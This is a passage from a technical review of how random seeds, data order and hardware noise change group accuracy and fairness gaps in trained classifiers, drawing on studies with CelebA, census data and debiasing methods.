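The variance is highest when n_g = λ, where it equals σ²/(4λ). With fewer examples, the penalty keeps the estimate near zero whatever the labels are. With more, the noise in the labels averages out. The groups with one and 100 examples are equally stable, but the lender nearly always refuses the first and approves the second. The decision for the group with ten examples depends on chance. A moderately small group can therefore be unstable while a very small one is consistently wrong, which may partly explain the very low accuracy on blond men discussed later.

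Without the penalty (λ = 0), the variance in this model is σ²/n_g, which has no peak and only rises as the group gets smaller. This agrees with Neal's claim that a smaller dataset can only increase variance. Neal's networks had no such penalty, but many networks in practical use do.

All the variance in this model comes from noisy labels in newly drawn training sets. Ridge regression has only one solution for a given dataset, so two runs with different seeds would agree exactly, and the result applies to seeds only by analogy. The model also gives everyone in a group the same prediction, so all of its variance is shared across the group, which need not be true of a neural network.

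The model depends on a random seed if we remove the penalty, start each group's estimate at a random value, and let every training example move it 1% of the way towards that example's label. After five passes through the data, the estimate for a group of 10 has moved 50 times and keeps about 60% of its starting value. The estimate for a group of 100 has moved 500 times and keeps less than 1%. In this version, fewer examples always mean more variance from the starting value, with no peak. The effect fades with longer training: after 50 passes, the estimate for the group of 10 would also keep less than 1%. Jordan's finding that briefly trained networks differed much more in quality than fully trained ones fits this pattern, although he did not study groups.

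Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analysed a model closer to a neural network, with a random first layer that training leaves unchanged. In their formula, a group's variance includes the label noise of both groups, because they share a model. Noisy labels in the majority can therefore make predictions for the minority less stable. But if neither group had label noise, the variance term would be zero despite the random layer, and any effect of that layer would count as bias. This formula doesn't isolate seed variance either. They also found that training one model on both groups could produce a larger gap in error between the groups than training a separate model for each, even when the groups were the same size.

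### Distance from the decision boundary

Decisions about a group can also be unstable because many of its members are borderline cases. A classifier usually produces a score between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold, often 0.5. A small change in the model can flip the decision for someone who scores 0.51, but not for someone who scores 0.9. Liu and colleagues measure a person's margin from the threshold as twice the distance between that person's average score and 0.5.

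Suppose that changing the seed moves each score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. Someone with an average score of 0.9 is eight standard deviations above the threshold of 0.5, so their prediction will practically never flip. Someone with an average of 0.55 will fall below the threshold in about 16% of runs, and two runs will disagree about that person 27% of the time. If a fifth of one group and a fiftieth of another have an average score of 0.55, and everyone else is far from the threshold, churn will be 5.3% in the first group and 0.5% in the second, regardless of the groups' sizes. If the test includes equal numbers of people from each group, the first group will also have ten times the test-sample noise, measured as a variance.

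Borderline cases are not necessarily more common in minorities. A good model gives scores near 0.5 to people whose outcomes are hard to predict. Using one of their methods, Chen and colleagues estimated the noise in the census data at between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. Men are the larger group in that dataset, so borderline cases are probably more common in the majority there.

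A flip also doesn't always change accuracy. Suppose one run gives everyone in a group a slightly higher score, so people just below the threshold cross it. If the scores are calibrated for that group, about half of these people are truly positive, so the run corrects about as many mistakes as it adds and accuracy barely changes. But the group's false negative rate falls, because it counts only the positive cases.

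In a group with only positive cases, higher scores can correct mistakes but can't create new ones that would cancel out the gain. High-earning women, whose prediction flips a later section covers, are such a group. If their scores rise and fall together from run to run, the group's accuracy can have a large true variance while accuracy on women as a whole hardly changes.

Scarce training data can itself create borderline cases. In the regression example, the average estimate for the group with ten examples is exactly 0.5, so its decision is equally likely to go either way. A high rate of borderline cases in a minority group therefore does not prove that its members are inherently harder to classify.

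### Does a group's share of the training data predict sensitivity?

If scarcity were the main cause of instability, a group's share of the training data should be a good predictor of how much a model's accuracy on that group varies between seeds. Several studies have tested a related idea, but they measured average performance, not variation between seeds.

Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, studied a linear classifier that learns from two groups, one new example at a time, where each group has its own rule linking features to labels. They derived a formula for the error on each group throughout training and found that the group the classifier favours can change twice. In their example, it first favoured the group with the larger share of the data and the stronger label imbalance, then the group with more widely varying features. The groups' shares became decisive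 only near the end of training, and then only together with feature spread. If the learning steps are small, the final classifier favours the group with the larger product of share and feature spread (measured as a standard deviation). A group with 20% of the examples would therefore be favoured if its features varied more than four times as widely as the other group's.

Jain and colleagues found a similar result with a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10 images, using image brightness in place of feature spread. Changing the groups' shares made almost no difference for most of training.

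Their theory does not model differences between seeds, because the quantities that determine each group's error follow a single predictable path as the number of features grows. Real networks are finite, and their runs may progress at slightly different speeds. If so, a group's error would vary more between runs if it is still falling when training stops than if it has levelled off. The group that the model learns last is not necessarily the smallest.

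*How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that, in the networks it analysed, giving a group a larger share of the training data could improve or worsen performance on that group. The paper's upper limit on error rises when the group with the narrowest feature spread loses share, and also when the group with the widest spread gains share. An upper limit can rise without the error itself rising, but the paper also reports that changing a group's share had opposite effects in different datasets.

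Liu and colleagues assume that part of a group's error is proportional to how hard the group is to learn and falls as a power of its number of training examples. If that part falls with the square root of the number of examples, a group that is twice as hard needs four times as many examples to bring it down to the same level. A group with an average share of the data could therefore count as under-represented if its cases were hard enough.

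Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested how a group's share of the training data affects accuracy on that group. They trained models on a random part of each dataset, then retrained only the last layer on eleven sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The tasks included finding disease in chest X-rays, classifying skin lesions and detecting toxic comments. Raising a group's share from 0% to 100% increased accuracy on that group by between 0 and about 14 points, according to straight lines fitted to averages over nine runs. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the retraining data included any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the retraining data included none from that source.

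The best predictor of these differences was how differently the model internally represented people from the two groups who had the same label. If the representations are similar, the model can learn about one group from examples of the other. A group's share of the original training data did not consistently predict the differences, and neither did the model's initial accuracy on the group or an imbalance in the group's labels. The study used its nine runs to average out noise, so it does not show whether the spread between runs also depended on a group's share of the data.

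Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on how much changing the groups' shares of the training data can affect a group's accuracy. If the distance between the groups' representations is at most ε, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the accuracies of two retrained models on a group can differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. For groups with the same mix of labels, the same reasoning applies to two final layers that differ only in their seed. The limit is loose. In an experiment with red and green digits, where colour was irrelevant to the task, the estimated distance was about 0.08, which would allow a difference of about 16 points, far more than most of the run-to-run changes discussed here.

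### How to tell few examples from harder examples

To test whether scarcity causes instability, researchers could take a large group that a model handles well and randomly replace some of its training examples with examples from other groups, which keeps the total constant. They would repeat this with different numbers of the group's examples left, retrain with many seeds for each number, and test on the same people each time. If scarcity causes instability, the true variance for the group should rise as its examples are removed, even though its members are no harder to classify than before. Based on the regression model, the variance could fall again when very few examples are left, as errors become consistent. Researchers could therefore miss the effect if they compared only the full data with almost none.

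If difficulty is the cause, borderline cases should be about equally unstable in every group. Researchers could test this by matching minority and majority members by margin and comparing their churn. Equal churn would suggest that difficulty explains the difference between the groups, and higher churn in the minority would suggest that scarcity is a cause. The margins should come from models trained on balanced data, because scarce data can push scores towards the threshold. If difficulty alone is the cause and the noise estimates are right, men in the census data should also have more churn than women.

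If scarcity matters only when a model represents groups differently, as the work on internal representations suggests, removing older patients from the chest X-ray data should hardly change the variance between seeds for that group. Removing one source of skin images should increase the variance for images from that source.

Longer training could also help separate the explanations. If the instability comes from random starting weights that the group's few examples have not yet corrected, more passes through the data should reduce it. People whose outcomes are hard to predict should still have scores near the threshold after longer training, unless the model starts to memorise its training labels.

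## Retraining image classifiers under seed and hardware noise

Zhuang and colleagues made an early, direct claim that training randomness affects under-represented groups most. They retrained image classifiers under three conditions. In the first, they left every source of randomness active, as most people do. In the second, they forced the software to add numbers in a fixed order, which removed implementation noise and left only deliberate randomness. In the third, they fixed the seed, which left only implementation noise. They trained ten models from scratch in each condition, or five for the ImageNet networks, which take more compute to train.

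Zhuang and colleagues got their demographic results by training ResNet-18, a common image network, for 20 passes through CelebA. They do not name the label the network predicted, but their counts by sex are identical to those for blond hair in *ExMap* (2024), a paper on classifiers that rely on misleading cues. The table gives the run-to-run spread in percentage points.

| Measure and group | All randomness | Deliberate randomness only | Implementation noise only |
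|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyone | 0.045 | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Accuracy, old people | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.214 |
| Accuracy, men | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| False negative rate, everyone | 0.537 | 0.389 | 0.445 |
| False negative rate, old people | 0.815 | 0.335 | 0.939 |
| False negative rate, men | 2.475 | 1.816 | 1.610 |

With all sources of randomness active, accuracy on old people varied 3.3 times as much as overall accuracy, and the false negative rate for men varied 4.6 times as much as the overall rate. Zhuang and colleagues attribute both results to a shortage of positive examples, since blond men make up 0.8% of the training photographs and blond old people 2.5%. Men as a whole are not scarce, and accuracy on them varied barely more than overall accuracy, so the factor of 4.6 applies only to blond men.

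Ten runs also give an imprecise estimate of how much accuracy varies. In the table, overall accuracy varied twice as much with implementation noise alone as with all randomness active. Adding randomness is unlikely to halve the spread, so much of that difference is probably chance.

### What the size of the test groups predicts

Test-sample noise alone would produce ratios above 1. Suppose that errors on different photographs are independent across runs, as Jordan found they nearly are on CIFAR-10, and that a group has the same average per-example variance as everyone else. The ratio of the group's spread to the overall spread is then

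√(N/n)

where n is the number of test cases behind the group's figure and N is the number behind the overall figure. Zhuang and colleagues reported the observed ratios but did not compare them with this prediction.

*ExMap* and *HSFM* (2026), another paper on misleading cues, both count 180 blond men and 2,480 blond women in CelebA's test set. The predictions for old people assume that they make up the same share of the test set as of the training data, where they are 22% of everyone and 17% of blond people. The CelebA rows list the observed ratios for the three conditions in the order given above.

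| Measure | Test cases in the group | Test cases overall | Predicted ratio | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one CIFAR-10 class | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 | At most 4 |
| Accuracy, one CIFAR-100 class | 100 | 10,000 | 10 | At most 23 |
| False negative rate, men | 180 | 2,660 | 3.8 | 4.6, 4.7, 3.6 |
| False negative rate, old people | About 440 | 2,660 | 2.5 | 1.5, 0.9, 2.1 |
| Accuracy, old people | About 4,400 | 19,962 | 2.1 | 3.3, 1.8, 2.4 |
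| Accuracy, men | 7,715 | 19,962 | 1.6 | 1.1, 0.9, 0.6 |

No class in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 is under-represented, because all classes within each collection have the same number of photographs. The observed figures are also for the least stable class in each collection. Ten runs give only a rough standard deviation, so even if CIFAR-10's ten classes were equally stable, the highest class estimate would typically be about 4.3 times the overall spread. The observed 4 is therefore not evidence that some classes are less stable than others. For a hundred equally stable classes, the highest estimate would typically be about 16 times the overall spread, so the 23 for CIFAR-100 does suggest that stability differs between classes. Difficulty could explain this, since a class with twice the average per-example variance would raise the 16 to about 23.

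For blond men, two of the three ratios are above the prediction and one is below it. If the true ratio were 3.8, ten runs could easily give anything from about 2 to 8. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that a network with standard training was only 45% accurate on blond men. In a group of 180 with that accuracy, test-sample noise alone could produce a spread of up to 3.7 points. The largest spread that Zhuang and colleagues observed was 2.5 points, so test-sample noise could explain all of it, though true variance could also contribute.

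The results for old people fit the scarcity explanation poorly. If the model was unstable because the training data had too few blond old people, the instability should be clearest in the false negative rate, which covers only blond people. But that rate varied less than group size predicts in all three conditions. Accuracy on old people varied more than predicted in two conditions and less in one. With ten runs, a true ratio of 2.1 could be measured as anything from about 1.1 to 4. Men's accuracy varied less than predicted in every condition, probably because almost 98% of the men in the test set aren't blond and most of them are easy to classify.

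The noise depends on more than the number of test cases. *ProME* (2026) proposes a training method meant to improve accuracy on the group a model classifies least accurately. Over ten seeds, worst-group accuracy on CelebA had a standard deviation of 0.51 points, about a fifth of the spread in the experiment by Zhuang and colleagues. If the worst group was blond men, as it usually is with standard training, 0.51 points is less than one photograph out of 180. The two experiments differ in more than the training method, but they suggest that a model can be quite consistent on a small test group if few of the group's members are borderline.

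*ProME* reports a similar figure, 0.62 points, for Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has only 56 training photographs but 642 test photographs. According to *ExMap*, the dataset's creators enlarged the small groups in the test data to measure accuracy on them better. Waterbirds is therefore better suited than CelebA to testing whether scarce training data makes a model unstable. *HSFM* also uses a version of CelebA with equal test groups of only 100 photographs each.

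### Errors that cancelled out

The ratio of 3.3 for old people has another weakness. With all randomness active, overall accuracy had a standard deviation equivalent to about 9 of the 19,962 photographs. But the standard deviation was about 14 for the number of blond people the model missed, and about 13 for the number of other people it wrongly labelled blond. If these two numbers had varied independently, the total number of errors would have had a standard deviation of nearly 20 rather than about 9.

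Overall error varied less because runs that missed fewer blond people tended to label more other people blond. The implied correlation between the two kinds of error is about −0.8. Without this offset, the overall spread would have been about 0.098 points instead of 0.045, and the ratio for old people would have been 1.5, below the 2.1 that group size predicts. Much of the apparent instability for old people is therefore due to unusually stable overall error.

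The offset also suggests real differences between runs. We would expect it if some runs applied the label "blond" more readily to everyone, which would give the false negative rate some true run-to-run variance. The evidence is mixed, however, because the implied correlation was about −0.45 with deliberate randomness only and slightly positive with implementation noise only. Even if the two kinds of error were unrelated, ten runs would produce a correlation beyond ±0.63 about one time in twenty, so the original offset stands out from chance but these two correlations do not.

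Most of the offset came from women, who make up 93% of the blond people in the test set, so the clearest sign of true variance in these results is in the larger group. Separating true variance from noise for blond men would require each run's prediction for each of their 180 photographs.

### Debiasing methods retrained with the same seed

Debiasing methods change the training data or procedure to reduce a fairness gap. Qian, Pham and colleagues measured how much the results of these methods depend on implementation noise in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021). They tested 22 debiasing methods and five standard models on four image datasets. They ran each one 16 times with the same seed, producing 432 trained models, and measured seven kinds of fairness gap.

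Among 189 combinations of method and measure, the largest variation between runs was in a CelebA classifier with a debiasing penalty. Its gap between the sexes in the rate of positive decisions ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 percentage points, a difference of 12.6 points. The corresponding range for a standard model on another dataset was less than 0.1 points.

Test-sample noise cannot explain the 12.6 points. CelebA's test set has 7,715 men and 12,247 women. Even if the model classified every photograph by an independent coin toss, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across runs, but Qian and colleagues observed 2.9. The decisions on many photographs must have changed together. This is much stronger evidence of true variance than the ratios that Zhuang and colleagues reported, but both groups are large.

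The gap between groups also doesn't show which group's rate changed from one run to the next. If one run gives a positive label to 50% of women and 20% of men, the gap is 30 points. It could grow to 40 points in another run because the rate for men fell to 10% or because the rate for women rose to 60%. If both rates fell by ten points, the gap would stay the same, although many people of both sexes would get a different decision. To find out whether a smaller group is less stable, researchers need each group's rate in every run.

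A gap can also look very unstable when very few decisions change. For some labels, a disparate impact measure based on the ratio of the groups' rates went from 0% (equal rates) in one run to 100% (one group never gets the label) in another. Qian and colleagues call this a complete fairness failure for a single class. But in the standard model where it happened, the difference between the groups' rates never changed by more than 1.6 points for any label. The affected labels must have been rare, so a few photographs could move the ratio from one extreme to the other.

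Small changes matter if a rule has a fixed cutoff. In one case, disparate impact was 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in another, on either side of a 20% limit used in a US legal case. A company could train two models with the same data, code and seed, and pass such a test with one but fail it with the other.

Relying on a single run can also make a debiasing method look better than it is. Qian and colleagues tested gradient reversal, which trains a network to hide information about the protected group. In one pair of runs, it reduced a measure of bias from 7.8% to 6.1%, but averaged over 16 runs, it increased the measure from 7.4% to 8.7%. In 14 of 154 comparisons between a debiasing method and a standard model, the method was worse on average but could still look better in a single run. They also surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning and found that only 11 had used several identical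 runs.

In a poster about the study, Qian and colleagues report that debiasing increased the variance of the fairness gap in 53 of the 154 comparisons. In the paper, they report an increase in 36 of the 103 comparisons in which debiasing reduced the gap. Before testing for a change in variance, they adjusted for the average size of each gap. A method that halves the average gap without changing its standard deviation doubles the relative variation, so it can count as increasing variance even though its runs differ by as many points as before. The 53 cases therefore show that debiased gaps often varied more relative to their average size, which does not always mean that the models had become less stable.

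### Changing only the arithmetic of a finished model

Implementation noise can also arise after training, when a finished model makes predictions on different hardware. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured this effect separately by keeping each model's weights, the test records and the decision threshold fixed and changing only how the computer multiplied and added numbers. Their models predicted income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission from public records. Two were language models that read each record as text, and the others were smaller models commonly used for tables of data.

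The smaller language model made 204,204 decisions. Using TF32, a faster but less precise form of arithmetic, changed 41 of them on one graphics processor and 39 on another. The changed decisions all involved people whose scores were very close to the threshold. Only 22 decisions changed on both processors, so the hardware partly determined who got a different decision.

Zhang and Chu then checked whether these changes affected the verdicts of fairness audits, such as whether the gap between two groups' selection rates was within five percentage points. No verdict changed under the tests they had chosen in advance, which counted every record equally. With survey weights, which make census records represent the whole population, one verdict changed because the gap had been just under the limit, at 4.999 points. It rose to 5.01 points on one processor and 5.03 on the other.

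A single changed decision can still matter when a test group is small. Only 43 of the readmitted hospital cases were Hispanic patients. On one processor, the language model flagged 10 of them instead of 11. Together with one change among 1,731 Caucasian cases, this made a gap between the groups lose statistical significance in an additional test that relies on large samples. Under exact tests, which suit small groups better, the gap was not significant with either form of arithmetic.

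Zhang and Chu also retrained one of their models, a small neural network, with a new seed for each dataset. Their results let us compare retraining directly with changes to the finished network, including the lower-precision settings that companies use to make models cheaper to run. Most of those settings round the weights as well as changing the arithmetic.

| Change to the neural network | Decisions changed per dataset | Audit verdicts changed, out of 60 | Largest change in a fairness gap (points) |
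|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | At most 31 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Lower-precision settings | 8 to 860 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Retraining with a new seed | 1,587 to 2,594 | 6 | 5.9 |

The new seed changed between 3.4% and 8.0% of the decisions in each dataset, so retraining is a much larger concern than rounding differences in a finished model. This is probably because a rounding difference during prediction passes through the network only once, whereas one during training changes the weights, and every later adjustment builds on that change. Summers and Dinneen's experiment with a single altered weight is an extreme example of this buildup. Lower-precision settings come closer to the effect of retraining, and one of them changed 4.1% of the smaller language model's decisions on the hospital data.

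Zhang and Chu added the comparison with retraining after seeing their other results, and one new seed per dataset is too few to show how much a typical retraining would change the results. Four of the six changed verdicts concerned statistical significance, and two concerned whether groups were close enough to count as equivalent. None was a simple pass or fail against the five-point limit.

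## Which source of randomness moves group accuracy most

Zhuang and colleagues separated implementation noise from deliberate randomness, but their experiment could not distinguish the effect of starting weights from that of data order. Ganesh and colleagues varied these two sources separately and measured a fairness gap in census and photograph data. Nearly all the variation in the gap came from data order rather than starting weights. Most experiments on overall accuracy had a different result, partly because they did not measure a fairness gap and perhaps also because the models were trained differently.

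### Holding data order or starting weights fixed

Ganesh and colleagues' main task was to predict whether each of 195,665 Californians earned more than $50,000 a year, using ten facts about each person from 2018 census data. The other two tasks were to predict employment for 378,817 Californians and to recognise smiles in CelebA's photographs. For the photographs, an existing image network, which was kept fixed, first turned each picture into a list of numbers. In all three tasks, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and used the same training and test split throughout.

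The researchers used one seed to set the starting weights and another to set the data order. When the data-order seed was fixed, the order still changed from epoch to epoch, but all runs saw the same order in a given epoch. The researchers trained 50 runs with both seeds varying, 50 with only the starting weights varying and 50 with only the data order varying. When both varied, the average odds gap between women and men after 300 epochs ranged from roughly 6% to 9%, while the F1 score stayed between about 79% and 80%. The gap varied about as much when only the data order changed, and far less when only the starting weights did.

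From epoch 100 to epoch 300, changes in the gap had an average correlation of 0.94 between pairs of runs with the same data order but different starting weights, compared with 0.04 between pairs with the same starting weights but different data orders.

If each run's curve is the sum of a part that depends on data order and an unrelated part specific to that run, the correlation between two runs with the same order equals the share of variance due to data order. A correlation of 0.94 would then mean that data order causes 94% of the variance from epoch to epoch. If the gap jumps between epochs 180 and 181 in one run, it will nearly always jump there in other runs with the same order.

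The correlation of 0.04 is weaker evidence, because a correlation ignores constant differences. If one set of starting weights made the gap two points larger in every epoch, the gaps in runs with those weights could still rise and fall independently, and the correlation would be low. The comparison at epoch 300 is more convincing, because if starting weights had a large lasting effect, the gap would have varied widely even among runs with the same data order.

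The correlation for runs with the same order was 0.89 in the employment task and 0.92 in the smiling task. It stayed above 0.9 with two other fairness measures, smaller batches, a higher learning rate and a larger network, but fell to 0.80 with 30% dropout. The researchers used the epoch number as the dropout seed in every run, so this experiment does not show how much variation dropout itself causes. Ginjala and colleagues checked that in speech models, as a later section explains.

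A high correlation identifies a cause, but it does not prove that accuracy on the whole population varies between runs. A given data order could repeatedly change the predictions for the same few people in the test set without changing accuracy on the population. This is unlikely to explain all of the variation, because the test set had about 39,000 people. Suppose that high-earning women, low-earning women, high-earning men and low-earning men each had only 3,900 members, and that independent coin tosses decided the predictions for a fifth of each group in every run. Test-sample noise would then give average odds a standard deviation of less than 0.4 points, and 50 runs would typically span about 1.6 points, compared with the observed span of roughly three points.

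### Whose predictions changed

Ganesh and colleagues then divided people by both sex and income. High-earning women had the fewest training examples, and the share of them whose prediction changed at least once between epochs 100 and 300 was almost twice that of any other group. Across all four groups, the smaller the group, the larger the share of its members whose prediction changed. The smallest group also had the most changeable predictions in the other two tasks.

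Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian neural network, two ways of estimating uncertainty, ranked the groups in the same way. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on while a trained model makes predictions, so each prediction uses a different part of the network. A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each weight and draws new ones for each prediction. For each method, the researchers made 1,000 predictions per person and took the standard deviation. Both estimates depend partly on how difficult a person is to classify, since a classifier's score usually responds most to small changes when it is close to 0.5. People with borderline scores would therefore tend to look uncertain whatever their group.

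The main problem with small test groups is that they increase the run-to-run spread of the group's accuracy. Counting the people whose predictions changed avoids this. If 12% of a group's members are prone to change, the expected share is 12% whether the test includes 100 of them or 10,000, though the smaller sample gives a less precise estimate. With 3,900 people, a share of 10% would have a standard error of about half a percentage point, so sampling error could not explain a nearly twofold difference.

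However, the count mostly shows how many people in a group are borderline, not how often their predictions change, so it differs from churn between two runs. Someone with a 1% chance of a changed prediction in each epoch has an 87% chance of at least one change in 200 epochs, and someone with a 30% chance is practically certain to have one, but both usually count once.

It also cannot separate rarity from difficulty, particularly because these groups are defined by the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a model gives 1,000 women well-calibrated scores for high income, near 0.5 for 200 of them and near 0.1 for the other 800. About 100 of the first set and 80 of the second will be high earners. Borderline cases therefore make up 100 of the 180 high earners (56%) but only 100 of the 820 low earners (12%). More training data would not change these proportions if the scores stayed the same.

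If a model is calibrated, its borderline cases divide about equally between the two outcomes, so they make up a larger share of the rarer outcome. This alone could make predictions for high-earning women change more across training runs than predictions for low-earning women. It does not explain the difference between high-earning women and high-earning men, which depends on how many borderline cases each sex has. Ganesh and colleagues did not compare women and men with similar scores, so their result is consistent with an effect of scarce training data but does not prove it.

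### How the last batches change the gap

To test how quickly data order takes effect, the researchers took 1,000 saved models from different epochs of 50 runs and trained them all on the same extra batches of 128 people. The gaps differed widely at first but gradually became more alike, and they were much closer together after 200 batches, less than a fifth of an epoch.

The direction of the change was also predictable. The 1,000 models moved towards a small gap when the batches came from the end of an epoch that had left another model with an unusually small gap, and towards a large gap when that epoch had left an unusually large one. When the researchers instead gave all the models the same batches from random points in those epochs, the models still became more alike but no longer moved towards the expected gap.

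This is why the researchers could change group accuracy deliberately in the reordering experiment described in the introduction. They built the last batches with the chosen ratio of high to low earners until they ran out of suitable examples, and put the rest at the start of the epoch.

Ordering the training data to end with equal numbers of high- and low-earning women made the gap about as small as standard debiasing methods did. Ending with three low earners for every high earner increased the gap, even in models trained with those methods. In models trained with reweighing, which already gives rare combinations of sex and income more weight, the balanced order increased the gap by shifting the bias against the majority.

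The earlier model with a random starting value shows why recent batches can matter so much. Each training example moves a group's estimate 1% of the way towards that example's label, so an example from *k* steps ago has a weight of 0.01 × 0.99^k in the current estimate. The last 200 examples have 87% of the total weight, so two runs that end with the same 200 examples lose 87% of their earlier difference. The estimate never settles, because each new example gets the same 1% weight. Ganesh and colleagues likewise found that the gap still fluctuated when they extended one run to 3,000 epochs.

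This model does not explain why a rare group would be especially sensitive to data order. If a group has only ten examples, all ten count almost equally toward the estimate in every epoch, so their order hardly matters. In a neural network, however, all groups share the same weights. A series of batches with few high-earning women could lower their scores as the network learns from everyone else's examples.

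### Using epochs in place of runs

If the last batches determine the gap, the end of each epoch is much like the end of a separate run, because every epoch has a new random order. Ganesh and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the gap at many epochs of one run instead of training many runs. They compared the gap at the end of 200 runs with the gap in epochs 100 to 300 of a single run. The two cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.07, so the share of runs with a gap below any given value was within 7 percentage points of the share of epochs.

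A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution, gave p = 0.712. This means that if the distributions were identical, a difference at least as large as the observed 0.07 would occur by chance about 71% of the time. The paper describes 0.712 as the probability that the distributions are the same, a common misreading of a p-value. With about 200 values in each sample, only a difference of roughly 0.14 or more would be significant at the 5% level, so the result supports the substitute but does not rule out moderate differences.

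Using 50 epochs of one run estimated the best achievable gap about as well as 50 complete runs, with a fiftieth of the computing. But the method works only if starting weights and early training have no lasting effect. If some runs had a larger gap than others throughout training, the epochs of one run would understate the spread across runs.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested a similar shortcut on one-billion-parameter language models. They trained ten models that differed in starting weights and ten that differed in data order. For each benchmark, they compared the variation between models with the variation over the last saved versions of a single run. The two kinds of variation were closely related across benchmarks, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order.

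A high R² means that benchmarks with more variation late in one run also tend to vary more between runs. The two amounts can still differ, because doubling the variation between runs on every benchmark would leave R² unchanged. Part of the relationship may also come from benchmarks with few questions, whose scores are noisier both within a run and between runs. Heineman and colleagues did not examine demographic groups.

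### Experiments that rank the sources differently

Summers and Dinneen trained 100 CIFAR-10 networks for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when only starting weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for data augmentation and 0.22 for implementation noise. Two runs disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of images, whichever source varied. If the four sources had contributed variance independently, varying them all together would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.47 points, but the actual figure was 0.26.

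Their explanation is that training magnifies almost any small difference. Over 100 runs, the tiny change to one starting weight described in the introduction produced a spread of 0.21 points and 10.6% disagreement. Once one source of randomness has made two runs diverge, the other sources add little further difference.

Jordan found that after 64 epochs, the spread was almost the same when only starting weights varied (0.158 points) as when starting weights, data order and augmentation all varied (0.160). After four epochs, the figures were 0.38 and 0.45, so the sources still made partly separate contributions. The earlier studies Jordan lists disagree about the ranking. Fort and colleagues (2019) found that data order affected churn less than starting weights did when the learning rate was too low. Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that fixing the starting weights reduced churn but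 fixing the data order did not. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that data order mattered more than starting weights.

Later work has not settled which source matters most. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 models for each source of randomness on several datasets. In small networks trained on tabular data, the setup closest to the census experiments, starting weights usually caused the most variation in accuracy, the reverse of what Ganesh and colleagues found for the fairness gap. On image datasets, all the sources caused similar amounts of variation.

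*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared starting weights and data order in a language model, with five runs for each condition. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compared them in an image generator, using FID, a score for how closely generated images resemble real ones. The table gives the standard deviation across runs. The figures from Apicella and colleagues are for batches of 128, the size used in the census experiments.

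| Experiment | Measure | All sources vary | Only starting weights vary | Only data order varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (points) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Apicella and colleagues, spoken letters | Accuracy (points) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Apicella and colleagues, handwritten digits | Accuracy (points) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Apicella and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (points) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
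| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | Loss | 0.0082 | 0.0076 | 0.0072 |
| *The FID Lottery* | FID | 0.438 | 0.294 | 0.221 |

The language model results show no clear difference between the sources, because a standard deviation estimated from only five runs is uncertain by about a third. In the image generator, the largest single source was the random noise that the training task adds at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.336. Most classifiers do not have this source of randomness.

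The ranking can also depend on the data. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) gave data order an importance score of 0.46 on one dataset and −0.19 on another for fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), starting weights and data order had similar effects on accuracy for data unlike the training data, and neither affected accuracy on ordinary test data. None of these later experiments measured accuracy by demographic group, so they neither replicate nor refute the census result.

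### Whether the experiments measured the same thing

Summers and Dinneen measured overall accuracy and disagreement between runs, whereas Ganesh and colleagues measured a gap between women and men. Overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies mostly because of test-sample noise, which any source of randomness can produce by changing which borderline images a network gets right. A gap measured on thousands of people varies by several points only if many predictions change in the same direction.

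Two sources could therefore cause equal churn but affect a fairness gap very differently. Suppose new starting weights change the predictions for 5% of women, half from low to high income and half from high to low, so the share of women with a high-income prediction stays the same. If a new data order instead changes the predictions for 5% of women, but four fifths of the changes are from low to high, the share rises by three percentage points. Ganesh and colleagues did not report churn between runs for each source, and Summers and Dinneen did not report group results, so it is unclear whether this explains the disagreement.

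The census network's small size is probably not enough to explain it. Summers and Dinneen also tested a network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, and two runs disagreed on 24.2% of images when only the starting weights varied, against 24.9% when everything did. But in a linear model, which has no hidden layer, changing only the starting weights changed 0.5% of predictions, compared with 5.5% when everything varied. Training such a model can't get stuck in separate solutions, so the starting weights have little lasting effect.

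A small network that uses only ten facts about each person may behave more like a linear model than an image classifier does. This is an inference, and Apicella and colleagues' results on other tabular datasets seem to count against it. But their networks trained for far fewer steps (about 4,400 for the spoken letters, compared with 321,000 in the income task), so their starting weights had less time to lose influence.

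### Would a falling learning rate weaken the effect?

Summers and Dinneen lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve after a short warm-up, and Jordan lowered it steadily to zero. Ganesh and colleagues give a single learning rate of 0.001 and mention no schedule in either the main text or the appendix. They probably kept it constant, which would let the last batches change the model as much as earlier ones did.

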